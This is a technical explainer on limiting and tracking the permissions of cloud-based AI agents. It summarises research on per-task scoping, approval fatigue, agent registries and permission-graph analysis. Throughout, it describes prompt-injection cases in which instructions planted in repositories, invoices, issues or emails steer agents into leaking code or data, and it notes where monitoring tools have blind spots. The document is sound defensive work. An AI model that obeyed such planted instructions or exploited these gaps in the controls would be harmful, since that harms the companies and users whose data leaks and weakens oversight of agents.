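Some agents already depend on unfinished standards. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. For an invoice agent that works inside one cloud, the finished standards are enough to provide bound tokens with a fixed audience and a lifetime of an hour or less. If that agent hands part of its work to another company's agent, the two companies will have to agree between themselves how to pass on the first agent's limits and how quickly each will honour a revocation.

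## Can permissions be narrowed for each task?

Several research systems narrow an agent's permissions for each task, but in the only experiment covered here that used company-style tasks, about a fifth of the tasks lost a permission they needed. A short-lived token carries every permission of the agent's identity until it expires, including those for other tasks, so it doesn't narrow permissions for each task.

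### Why varied work leads to excess access

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent two more jobs: answering suppliers' emails about late payments, and checking invoices against contracts. Besides the permissions for calling its model, starting up and keeping logs, its identity now needs five:

| Permission | Enter an invoice | Answer a supplier | Check a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
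| Add rows to payments due | Yes | No | No |
| Read payments due | No | Yes | No |
| Send external email | No | Yes | No |
| Read contracts | No | No | Yes |

A reviewer would find that the agent uses every permission it has. But its identity always has access to both the contracts and external email, although no single job needs both. A hidden instruction in an invoice could therefore make the agent email the contracts to an outsider. Scoping permissions to each deployment doesn't prevent this, because all three jobs belong to one deployment.

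The company could split the agent into three, each with its own identity. That works for a few fixed jobs, but not for a general assistant whose next task nobody knows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where each repository holds a project's code. One common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires two read-only tools. An instruction planted in a public repository reportedly led an agent with this kind of access to publish its user's private code. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented that, but the user's next request might be to fix a program that won't build, which requires write access.

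In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The advice on agents that followed was for developers to scope permissions to the current task "rather than to a persistent agent identity", and to adjust the scope as the task changes. Per-deployment scoping attaches permissions to a persistent identity, but the two approaches can work together, with the identity setting the outer limit and the task a smaller one inside it. The company then needs something other than the identity to apply the smaller limit, because AgentCore's settings can't narrow a role for a single run.

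*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by role because changing a person's access for every task would take too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions it needs almost immediately.

### Noyan's experiment

Noyan tested this idea on 600 synthetic task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments. Each description came with the smallest set of permissions the task required, drawn from a list of 15 that included reading a database and sending external email. Noyan used 500 descriptions for training and held out 100 for testing.

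The system grants a permission only if three controls agree:

- A role limit lists everything a department's agents may use, whatever the task.
- A classifier, a program that assigns labels to text, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- A set of prohibitions removes one permission from certain risky pairs. For example, most departments' agents may not combine database access with web requests.

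The classifier is a small language model that took about 14 minutes to train. It gives each permission a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the recommended settings, the riskiest permissions need a score of 0.8, the middle tier 0.6 and the least risky 0.4.

To measure the results, Noyan gave the four riskiest permissions a weight of 3, the eight in the middle a weight of 2 and the remaining three a weight of 1. An agent with all 15 has a total weight of

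(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31

The score for a control is the average weight it removes per task, divided by 31.

| Control | Weight removed per task | Share of 31 | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role limit alone | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limit and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three controls | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

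Measuring from a starting point of 31 makes every control look better, because a company that already uses role limits wouldn't give every agent all 15 permissions. In a fairer comparison, the classifier still removed 78.3% of the weight that the role limit left in place.

### Why a higher score can be worse

The score counts every permission a control removes, whether or not the task needed it, so a control that grants nothing scores 100%. Suppose a task needs one permission of weight 3 and one of weight 2. A perfect control removes everything else and scores 26/31, or 83.9%. A control that also withholds the first permission scores higher, at 29/31, or 93.5%, but the agent can't finish the task.

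This affected the published results. Adding the role limit to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4% only because two tasks lost a permission they needed.

The score also makes the remaining access look worse than it was. The classifier left an average weight of 4.89 per task, but only 0.53 of that was unnecessary, so even a perfect classifier could have scored no more than about 86%. However, the weights rank permissions without measuring the harm each could do, so Noyan goes too far in suggesting that removing 85% of the weight closes 85% of the security risk.

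The system's main weakness is that it denies permissions that tasks need. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that the system should be used to block tasks only if fewer than 10% of tasks were denied a needed permission and precision was at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. The recommended settings reached a precision of 0.915 but denied a needed permission to 21% of tasks, and none of the six settings met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, denied a needed permission to 11% of tasks at its main settings. But its precision was 0.842, and it granted more access that tasks didn't need.

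The prohibitions added nothing once the classifier was in place, because it never granted a prohibited pair. Noyan also tested them without the classifier, as a fallback. They reduced the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the worst case, 28 data analysis tasks needed web requests but not uploaded files. The department's role limit included both, so the system removed web requests from all 28. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use both permissions in a pair would have avoided 56 of the 57 wrongful blocks across the three departments, though Noyan has not tested such a rule.

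All 600 descriptions were of legitimate tasks, and the same departments appeared in training and testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the classifier would perform during an attack or on a department absent from its training data.

### Elastic least privilege

Instead of predicting a task's permissions at the start, a company could let the agent request them as it works and charge it for holding them. Parkinson and colleagues call this elastic least privilege. It has five parts:

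- The baseline is the small amount of access the agent always has.
- The envelope is the most the agent may request without a change of policy. The agent's owner sets it.
- The ceiling, unlike an ordinary permission ceiling, forbids certain combinations, whatever the agent is willing to pay.
- A lease gives each extra permission an end time. In the proposal's example, an agent can hold read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20.
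- The budget pays for extra access and refills gradually. If it runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline.

A credential issuer outside the model applies these limits, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The cost of extra access is

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

where the sum covers every extra permission the agent holds. The power of a permission, w, could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

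The multiplier s increases as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the example, a session must not combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel through which the agent can send data out or change something. If φ is the share of these three properties already present, s = 1/(1 − φ), so s is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

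The last factor, h, penalizes repeated requests. It equals 1 for a first request and rises if the agent has made others recently. Each earlier request adds 0.25 × 2^(−m/30) to h, where m is the number of minutes since that request.

Suppose a user asks the coding assistant to fix a failing build in a public repository. The assistant's baseline permissions let it read public issues, which outsiders can write, so it already has one of the three properties.

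1. The assistant requests read access to the code. This costs 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, and the assistant spends six minutes finding the fault, for 9 units.
2. It then requests write access. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so s rises to 3 for everything the assistant holds. The earlier request raises h for the new permission to about 1.22. The total is 3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
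3. Six minutes later it has saved the fix, and it releases both permissions. The second stage has cost about 84 units, which brings the total to 93.

Requesting both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have totaled 240 units. Most of the reduction comes from giving up access early. Requesting both at the start but releasing them after 12 minutes would have brought the total to 144.

The proposal also describes an assistant that reads a malicious issue and starts requesting access to private repositories, one a minute. It gets eight before its remaining budget is too small for another, and the issuer sends the owner a single approval request that eventually covers 22 repositories. When the budget runs out about ten minutes later, the assistant loses access to all eight. It never publishes the code, because the ceiling forbids a session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data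 and a channel to the outside, and this session already has the first two. The budget limits how much access an agent can hold and for how long, but that doesn't prevent a leak, because an agent can copy a file in seconds.

The same ceiling would protect the company's contracts, because an agent that had read both a supplier's invoice and a contract could no longer send external email. It would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception.

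Elastic least privilege has not yet been tested in an experiment. Parkinson and colleagues ran a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, and they leave open how well it would work in practice. The limits also fail if the agent can get access without going through the issuer, for example by using a key that a developer left in its code. Showing prices to the agent may not achieve much by itself. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that, on most models, privilege labels mainly delayed the choice of an unnecessarily powerful tool.

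### Progent, MiniScope and PAuth

Three other systems differ in who decides the scope and what enforces it.

Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives a language model the user's task and has it write a list of permitted tool calls, including their arguments. The model proposes changes to the list as the agent works. A solver, a program that compares the lists logically, determines whether each change would permit anything new. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the list but requires approval for changes that widen it. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the current list.

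On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers set it to approve every expansion of the agent's permissions automatically. Only 6% of permission changes were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. The main test used GPT-4o, an older model. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it.

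According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), MiniScope selects permissions that cover an agent's proposed plan and routes the agent's requests through an intermediary, so the agent never holds reusable credentials. Zhou and Zhang point out that how well this limits access depends on the plan. If one plan processes records locally and another sends a larger set to an outside service, even the smallest set of permissions for the second plan exposes more data than the task requires.

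PAuth moves the decision to the services the agent calls. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase works out from the user's text what call it should receive, and Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi, but not $101 or a payment to anyone else. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls. It assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully, and that each service can use a language model to interpret it.

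| System | Who decides the scope | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's system | A classifier, within role limits and prohibitions | The service that issues the agent's credentials |
| Elastic least privilege | The agent, within limits that people set | The credential issuer |
| Progent | A language model, with approval for any expansion | A check on each tool call |
| MiniScope | A program that selects permissions for a plan | An intermediary that holds the credentials |
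| PAuth | Each service, from the user's text | The service that receives the call |

For a cloud agent, the last column matters as much as the test results. Progent blocks tool calls but leaves the execution role unchanged. If a permitted tool runs code, that code might obtain the role's credentials and call the storage service directly. Either withholding the credential or adding a check at the service prevents this. PAuth gives the tightest control, down to the amount and recipient of a payment, but a company can't adopt it alone because the services have to support it too.

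### Approval fatigue

When a task needs more access than its scope allows, these systems generally refer the request to a person for approval. People may approve requests out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

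*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured mistakes more directly. 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

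The participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who judged every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant acted. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

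Fatigue alone doesn't explain this result well. Participants with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who judged every action, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3%. The study can't show why, and the two groups' prompts weren't fully comparable, because participants with rules saw only the actions they had marked "ask". But even those who judged every action approved about two in five actions that nobody had requested, so reducing the number of prompts won't be enough.

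The rules could have worked better for private data. Both actions involving it were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". The other categories were harder because a rule that allowed spending would cover both a taxi the user wanted and a lounge pass the user didn't. The study was also a simulation with no real money or data at stake, and an accounts clerk who handles the same kinds of request every day might do better.

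*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users couldn't always control those guardrails. The company with the invoice agent can do better by writing firm rules for the actions it already understands, such as never reading contracts while entering an invoice, and sending the clerk only the exceptions. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building each request from facts the credential issuer holds, such as the task and the access requested, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading explanation.

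### Ambiguous tasks

A clerk who types "sort out the Harper account" might want the agent to read some invoices, correct an entry or send an apology. The request doesn't specify which, so a system that derives permissions from it could grant too little access for the agent to do the task, or more than the clerk meant to give.

Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. Even when a user asks to transfer exactly $100 to Bob, an ordinary OAuth scope lets the agent transfer any amount to anyone, so scoping to the task improves security whenever the task is clear. When it is unclear, they suggest that the agent state its interpretation and the user confirm it. They are right about clear tasks, which include much routine work. But confirmation adds another prompt, and Yan's results suggest that people may approve it too readily.

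Even a clearly worded request can leave open which permissions an agent needs. Zhou and Zhang note that one plan for a task may need sensitive local data while another has to disclose information to an outside service, and neither is always preferable. There may therefore be no single smallest set of permissions to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose among the possibilities but does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. A company using such a system is relying on those costs to reflect its own priorities.

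Sometimes nobody can know which permissions a task needs until the agent has started. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to read other messages and post a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. Both the legitimate request and the malicious one reach the agent through email, so Progent requires approval before either can widen the agent's permissions.

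### Manipulated task descriptions

If the clerk pastes a supplier's email into her request, the supplier's words become part of the task description. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker had altered the description. The role limit would still apply, but it removed only 27.9% of the weighted access in the experiment. Progent is exposed in the same way at the start of a task, because it is designed to treat the user's request as trustworthy.

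One defence is to limit an agent's permissions before it sees any outside text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets a limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Any sub-agents get their permissions from within that limit. This protects against instructions the agent finds later, but not against those in text the user has already pasted in. It also suits Alice's to-do list poorly, since the agent would have to stop or ask for more access after reading her email.

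Another defence is to keep models out of the decision. For the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers supplied a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources for each task, and the service checked each call against it. The agent's model could not write or extend the list. This would suit the invoice agent, which has only three jobs. An ordinary program could choose the list based on where the work came from. A new file in the invoice bucket would always let the agent read invoices and add rows, whatever the file contained. But a general assistant has too many possible tasks for anyone to write a list for each.

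### Wrongful denials

If a company gave a system like Noyan's 200 varied tasks a day and it performed as it did in the test, it would withhold a needed permission from about 46 of them. Each of those tasks would fail or wait for someone to approve more access. Noyan argues that a security control should still favour denying high-risk permissions, because an attacker gains nothing from a permission the agent lacks. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument for PAuth. They expect most translation errors to cause an unnecessary approval request rather than a security breach.

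These arguments hold for a single task, but they leave out how people respond to repeated failures. Staff who have to intervene in 46 tasks a day are likely to approve requests without reading them or ask for the control to be removed. Either response could leave the agent with more access than a slightly looser classifier would have given it.

Better-defined permissions might reduce the conflict. Noyan found that the permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the unnecessary weighted access, and suggests splitting that permission by how sensitive the data is. In a hypothetical version that used a fixed list to decide on external email, precision rose to 0.940 and the share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%, still well above the 10% standard.

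A company can also run the classifier without letting it block anything, and record which permissions it would have withheld. This trial adds no protection, but it shows which kinds of task the classifier handles reliably. The company can then let it block permissions for those tasks and rely on the agent identity's ordinary limits for the rest.

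## How do you keep track of agent identities and what they can reach?

A company can keep track of its agents by recording each one, regularly comparing the records with what is running, and tracing each identity's permissions to everything it can reach. Without a record, a reviewer can't tell approved permissions from ones added later.

### What to record about each agent

A useful record has ten fields. The table fills them in for an invoice agent that runs on AWS.

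| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | Where the company can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, current version | The team that built it |
| Deployment | Production runtime in the accounts department's account | The provider's list of runtimes |
| Identity | Its own execution role | The runtime's settings |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable | The team |
| Purpose | Enter suppliers' invoices as payments due | The team |
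| Permissions | Read one bucket, add rows to one table, call one model, start up and keep logs | The role's policies and those of the resources |
| Credentials | One-hour tokens, no stored keys | The identity service and any secret store |
| Tools | Read a file, add a row | The agent's code and settings |
| Last use | Yesterday, 18:00 | The cloud's audit logs |
| Expiry date | 31 March, unless the owner renews it | The owner |

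The identity field may need more than one entry. AWS distinguishes an agent's directory identity from the service identity it uses to call AWS (the execution role on AgentCore). The record should always include the execution role, because the permissions are attached to it.

No cloud log contains an agent's owner, purpose or expiry date, so people have to supply them. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access*, by an executive at the identity company JumpCloud, recommends giving every production agent a named business owner and time-limited access. The expiry date is easy to leave out, but it gives someone a reason to check an agent that causes no problems.

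Both providers now offer catalogues that fill in some of the other fields. AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry generally available on August 31. Google has a product of the same name, and supported Google runtimes add their agents to it automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Register agents*. However, according to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, the registry can't automatically capture the network address, skills or agent identity if an agent doesn't use Agent2Agent, an open protocol through which agents describe their capabilities to one another. The catalogue entry for the company's invoice agent could therefore lack the agent identity, which the company would have to look up in the runtime's settings.

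These catalogues exist mainly to help people find and reuse agents. AWS has an approval workflow, but approval determines whether others can discover a record, not whether the agent may run. An unapproved agent with a working execution role could still read files.

The last-use field should come from the provider's audit logs, not from logs the agent writes itself, because one agent may be able to add entries to another's logs, as the AWS sample roles showed. AWS also publishes "last accessed" information for each role, usually within four hours, but it includes attempts that AWS refused, so a recent date may mean only that the agent tried to get access.

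### Agents that the cloud doesn't list

A provider's list of runtimes leaves out agents that run somewhere else. If the sales team turns on an agent in software it bought, the agent runs on the vendor's systems, and the company's cloud may show only an access key or an OAuth connection. Drift was this kind of agent. ITPro's article warns that such agents can inherit the permissions of the employee who created them and stay active after that person changes jobs. To find these agents, the company has to check its list of OAuth connections and the administration pages of each product it buys.

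An agent that uses a person's login is harder to spot, because the logs attribute its actions to that person. If a clerk gives an agent her password, every file it opens appears under her name. An unusually high rate of calls, or activity at night, might reveal the agent.

The best figures on how common these arrangements are come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body that surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how respondents' organisations represent an agent when it acts:

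| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A person's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Respondents could choose several answers, and the figures count organisations, not agents. An organisation with 50 agents under dedicated identities and one under an employee's login would appear in both rows. The survey therefore can't show what share of agents borrow an identity, but it suggests that many organisations have at least some that do.

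Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Respondents answered online about their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers against real accounts. Even a random sample of 228 would give the 43% figure a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and Baron doesn't describe the sample as random.

Baron's summary also overstates one result. It reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. In the detailed results, 32% said they could do so "very clearly", and the 68% includes everyone who gave a weaker answer. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

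Some of the less prominent answers are more relevant to record-keeping. A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials were replaced. Only 18% said an agent's access usually depends on its own permissions, while 23% said it usually depends on the requester's permissions. Security teams were the main owners of agent access at 28% of organisations, and identity teams at 9%. Another 9% of organisations had no clear owner.

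A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, with 418 responses, found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments. Token Security, another identity company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the same caution applies.

### Comparing the registry with what is running

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners say an organisation should keep a trusted registry that ties each identity to its authorised roles, periodically compare the registry with the live set of agents, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it.

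The comparison is a matter of sets. Let R be the identities in the registry and L the identities of agents that are running. Then:

- L − R contains agents that are running but unregistered.
- R − L contains agents that are registered but gone.
- R ∩ L contains agents on both lists, whose actual permissions the company can compare with those it approved.

Suppose the company's registry lists 20 agents and a scan of its clouds also finds 20, but only 18 identities are on both lists. The two unregistered identities belong to a developer's test agent and a contract-checking agent on Google Cloud. The two that the scan didn't find belong to a travel agent that the company retired in June and to the same contract-checking agent, which got a new identity from Google when someone deleted and redeployed it. The company should match the lists by identifier, because matching by name would have missed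 this change, even though the agent's old grants no longer applied and nobody had reviewed its new identity.

Among the 18 agents on both lists, the invoice agent has gained permission to start the reporting agent, which prepares weekly summaries for managers. Nobody approved this change. Another agent never received a permission listed in its record.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Running but unregistered | Block its access, keep its logs, and find its owner, who then registers or deletes it |
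| Registered but gone | Remove its grants and credentials, then close the record |
| More access than approved | Find out who added the permission and why, then remove or approve it |
| Less access than approved | Ask whether the agent needs the permission, and if not, take it out of the record |

The scan should use more than one source. An agent on an ordinary virtual machine won't appear in a list of agent runtimes, but its identity will appear in the audit logs if it has called a cloud service. Some agents also create sub-agents, and the Five Eyes guidance warns that operators can't always see them. If a sub-agent uses its parent's identity, the comparison will find only one identity for both agents.

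The agencies don't specify how often to compare the lists. A daily comparison would miss an agent that ran for an hour in between, so the third rule matters. Access has to be denied when an identity requests it, without waiting for the next review.

On AWS, a company could apply this with an organisation-wide rule that refuses requests from agent roles without a certain tag, which only the registry's administrators could set. The rule would miss an unregistered agent that shares a role with a registered one, or one that uses a clerk's login. It can also block legitimate work, such as a payroll run by an agent that someone forgot to register. The company could therefore begin by recording which requests the rule would refuse, and correct the registry before enforcing the rule.

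Anyone who can edit the registry can then let an agent in, so agents should not have permission to change it. The same guidance advises prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

### Finding orphaned grants

An orphaned grant is a permission that remains in a policy after the agent it was made for is gone. Since Google Cloud doesn't remove these automatically, the company should search its policies for the identifier in the retired travel agent's record and remove any grants it finds before it closes the record.

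A search based on the registry won't find grants to agents that nobody registered. To find those, the company can collect the set G of every agent identifier that appears in its policies and look at G − L. Google's identifiers make this fairly easy, since each one includes the full path of the resource that hosts the agent. If no resource exists at that path, the grant is an orphan.

Permissions left behind for a deleted agent's Google per-agent identity are inactive, but a leftover AWS role or custom service account still works, and anyone allowed to attach it to a new program can use its permissions. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes a tool that finds roles with no activity for a chosen number of days. The company should deal with unused agent roles before the inactive Google permissions, and delete each role once its owner confirms that the agent is gone.

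### Computing reach from the inventory

To judge how serious the unapproved permission in the example is, the company has to know what the reporting agent can reach in turn. The permission looks minor on its own, since a summary of payments isn't very sensitive.

It can work this out with a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each identity and each resource is a point. An arrow runs from an identity to a resource if the identity has a usable permission there, after ceilings and denials. An arrow runs from one identity to another if the first can take on the second or direct a program that runs under it. In symbols,

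Reach(a) = the union of P(i) for every identity i in U(a)

where P(i) is the set of effective permissions of identity i, and U(a) contains a itself and every identity that can be reached from a by following arrows.

Suppose the reporting agent can run code, and its role can take on a third role, which the company created for closing the accounts each month. The month-end role reads the salary files to calculate staff costs. Starting from the invoice agent, the company adds identities one step at a time:

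| Step | Identity added | How the previous identity can use it | What it adds to the invoice agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Invoice agent's role | (Start) | Read invoices, add rows to payments due, call one model |
| 1 | Reporting agent's role | Can start the reporting agent and send it requests | Read payments due |
| 2 | Month-end role | Can take on the role | Read salary files, write to the ledger |
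| 3 | None | No further arrows | Nothing, so the search stops |

The invoice agent can therefore reach the payroll data in three moves. Two ordinary reviews could miss this. A check of the invoice agent's permissions would show no access to salaries, and a check of who can read the payroll bucket would show the payroll agent and the month-end role, which both have good reason to read it. Neither check covers the two arrows between these identities, which create the problem.

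Those two arrows differ in strength. A program that takes on the month-end role gets all its permissions. But the invoice agent never holds the reporting agent's credentials. It can only send requests, which the reporting agent might refuse. If the reporting agent's only tool produced a fixed weekly total, the invoice agent probably couldn't use it to reach anything else. The company can mark these request-only arrows as conditional and check them with a live test.

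The graph can also leave out real routes. Unit 42's researchers got from one agent's image to another agent's conversations because the image contained an identifier, and no list of permissions would have shown that route. An agent might also write false notes to a store that a more powerful agent reads, which is the kind of influence Parisel's theory is meant to measure. Adding an arrow from each agent that writes to a store to each agent that reads it would cover the second case, but there would be many more paths to review.

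To close the path, the company should remove the unapproved permission that lets the invoice agent start the reporting agent, and also stop the reporting agent from taking on the month-end role. Suppose a wildcard lets all 19 of the other agents start the reporting agent. Removing only the invoice agent's permission would leave 18 similar paths, while blocking the reporting agent from the month-end role would close all 19. If the reporting agent needs figures from the ledger, the company can grant it read access to the ledger alone.

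### What the providers' tools can and can't find

AWS and Google Cloud each have tools for parts of this task. Some examine what policies allow, others predict the result of one request, and others replay past activity.

On AWS, IAM Access Analyzer translates policies into logic to work out what access they permit. The free version looks only for access from outside a "zone of trust", which is the customer's account or organisation. If the invoice agent could read the payroll bucket in the same account, the free version would not report it. A paid version covers internal access. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the paid version combines the policies of identities and resources with permissions boundaries and organisation-wide rules, but only for resources that the customer selects.

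When AWS (2025) launched the internal version, it checked storage buckets and two kinds of database daily. That would have included the salary files but not the memories and container images in Unit 42's AgentCore study, so customers should check whether the current version covers the resources they care about. It also doesn't work in organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. If more than 3,000 principals can access one resource, it returns an error instead of a list, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*, though the error is itself a useful warning.

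The AWS policy simulator predicts whether a request would succeed, without sending it. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* warns that the result can differ from what happens in the live account. The simulator doesn't evaluate resource control policies, which are organisation-wide limits on resources, so it may predict access that AWS would refuse. It can also make the more dangerous error of predicting a refusal when AWS would allow access, because it evaluates a resource's own policy only if the tester includes it. This would happen if the payroll bucket's policy gave the invoice agent access and the tester left that policy out. The results may also be wrong where one role takes on another, as in the example's path to the salary files.

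Google's Policy Analyzer lists which principals have which access, and Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies* includes agent identities among them. The tool reads only the policies that grant access. Google Cloud's *Policy Analyzer overview* notes that it ignores denials and principal access boundaries, so it can report access that the agent doesn't have. It also ignores the older access lists on storage buckets, so it can miss some of the agent's actual access. If a reviewer searches only the project that contains the payroll bucket, the results will leave out roles granted on the folder or organisation above that project.

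Policy Analyzer can extend a search to principals that can impersonate the service accounts it finds, but this option is off by default and isn't available in the web console. Google says the option runs one extra query for each service account in the results, so it may not follow a chain of several impersonations. Another Google feature, lateral movement insights, flags service accounts that can impersonate accounts in a different project. It rates all of these findings "low" severity, so a company that sorts its alerts by severity might never read them.

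| Tool | Question it answers | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Access Analyzer, internal access | Who in the organisation can access these resources? | Resources that nobody selected, unsupported types of resource |
| AWS policy simulator | Would this request succeed? | Resource policies left out of the test, resource control policies, one role taking on another |
| Google Policy Analyzer | Which principals have which access? | Denials, boundaries, storage access lists, grants above the chosen scope |
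| Google lateral movement insights | Which service accounts can impersonate others across projects? | Impersonation within one project |
| Google Policy Simulator | Which recent calls would a policy change affect? | Access that nobody used in the past 90 days, conditions, many types of resource |

None of these tools draws the whole graph, but a company can build the important part by working backward from its sensitive resources. In the example, it lists the identities that can read the payroll bucket, finds who can use each of those identities, and repeats that second step until no new names appear. This leads from the bucket to the month-end role, then to the reporting agent and the invoice agent. Starting from a few sensitive resources is better than starting from 20 agents, partly because Google allows each organisation only 20 free Policy Analyzer queries a day.

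### Removing permissions that an agent doesn't use

Logs can also show which permissions an agent has stopped using or never used. Google and AWS both use these records to suggest narrower access, but their coverage of agents is patchy.

Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that compares each principal's permissions with those it used over at most the last 90 days. A machine learning model identifies unused permissions that the principal will probably need, based on which permissions others tend to use together. But the tool doesn't support agent identities, and it recommends changes for service agents only if they hold one of the three broad basic roles (Owner, Editor and Viewer). It would therefore not recommend changes to the specialised role that Google's shared service agent receives by default, even if that role still covers every bucket in the project.

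On AWS, the difficulty is a lack of detail. AWS can draft a policy from up to 90 days of logs, but *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, from AWS, explains that the draft doesn't identify individual operations on data, such as reading a file from a bucket. The invoice agent mostly reads files, so someone would have to add that permission by hand. AWS's last-accessed information goes back further, at least 400 days for whole services. It could show that the agent used the storage service last April, but not whether it opened the invoice bucket or the audit archive.

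The main risk in trimming permissions by use is removing access that an agent rarely needs. Suppose the invoice agent reads the audit archive once a year, at the end of the tax year in April. A 90-day window chosen at random has only about a 25% chance (90/365) of including that call. Regular reviews make this worse. AWS recommends checking agents' permissions for drift every quarter. If the company used those reviews to remove permissions with no logged use in the previous 90 days, the first review more than 90 days after the call would remove access to the archive, and the agent would fail the following April.

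Irregular calls are harder to plan for. If the agent needs a permission to correct errors on average twice a year, at unpredictable times, the chance that a 90-day window contains no such call is

e^(−2 × 90/365) ≈ 0.61

so about three windows in five would suggest that the permission is unnecessary. Extending the window to 400 days reduces the figure to about 11%.

Recorded use can also make an unneeded permission look necessary. AWS's drafts and last-accessed information can both include refused calls, so an invoice agent that kept trying to delete a bucket could appear to need that permission even if AWS refused every attempt. If a hidden instruction led the agent to delete the bucket and AWS allowed it, the deletion would look like ordinary use in the log. On Google Cloud, even checking whether an identity holds a permission counts as using it, so a company that tests its agents' permissions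 every week could make every permission it tests look necessary.

The purpose field in the registry helps with both problems, because it gives the company something to compare with the logs.

| | The purpose requires it | The purpose doesn't require it |
|---|---|---|
| **Used recently** | Keep it | Investigate before removing it |
| **Not used recently** | Keep it, or grant it only when needed | Remove it |

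The annual archive permission belongs in the bottom left. The company could keep it permanently and note the reason in the record, or grant it for two weeks each April. The second choice gives a hijacked agent much less time to use the permission, but someone has to remember to grant it each year.

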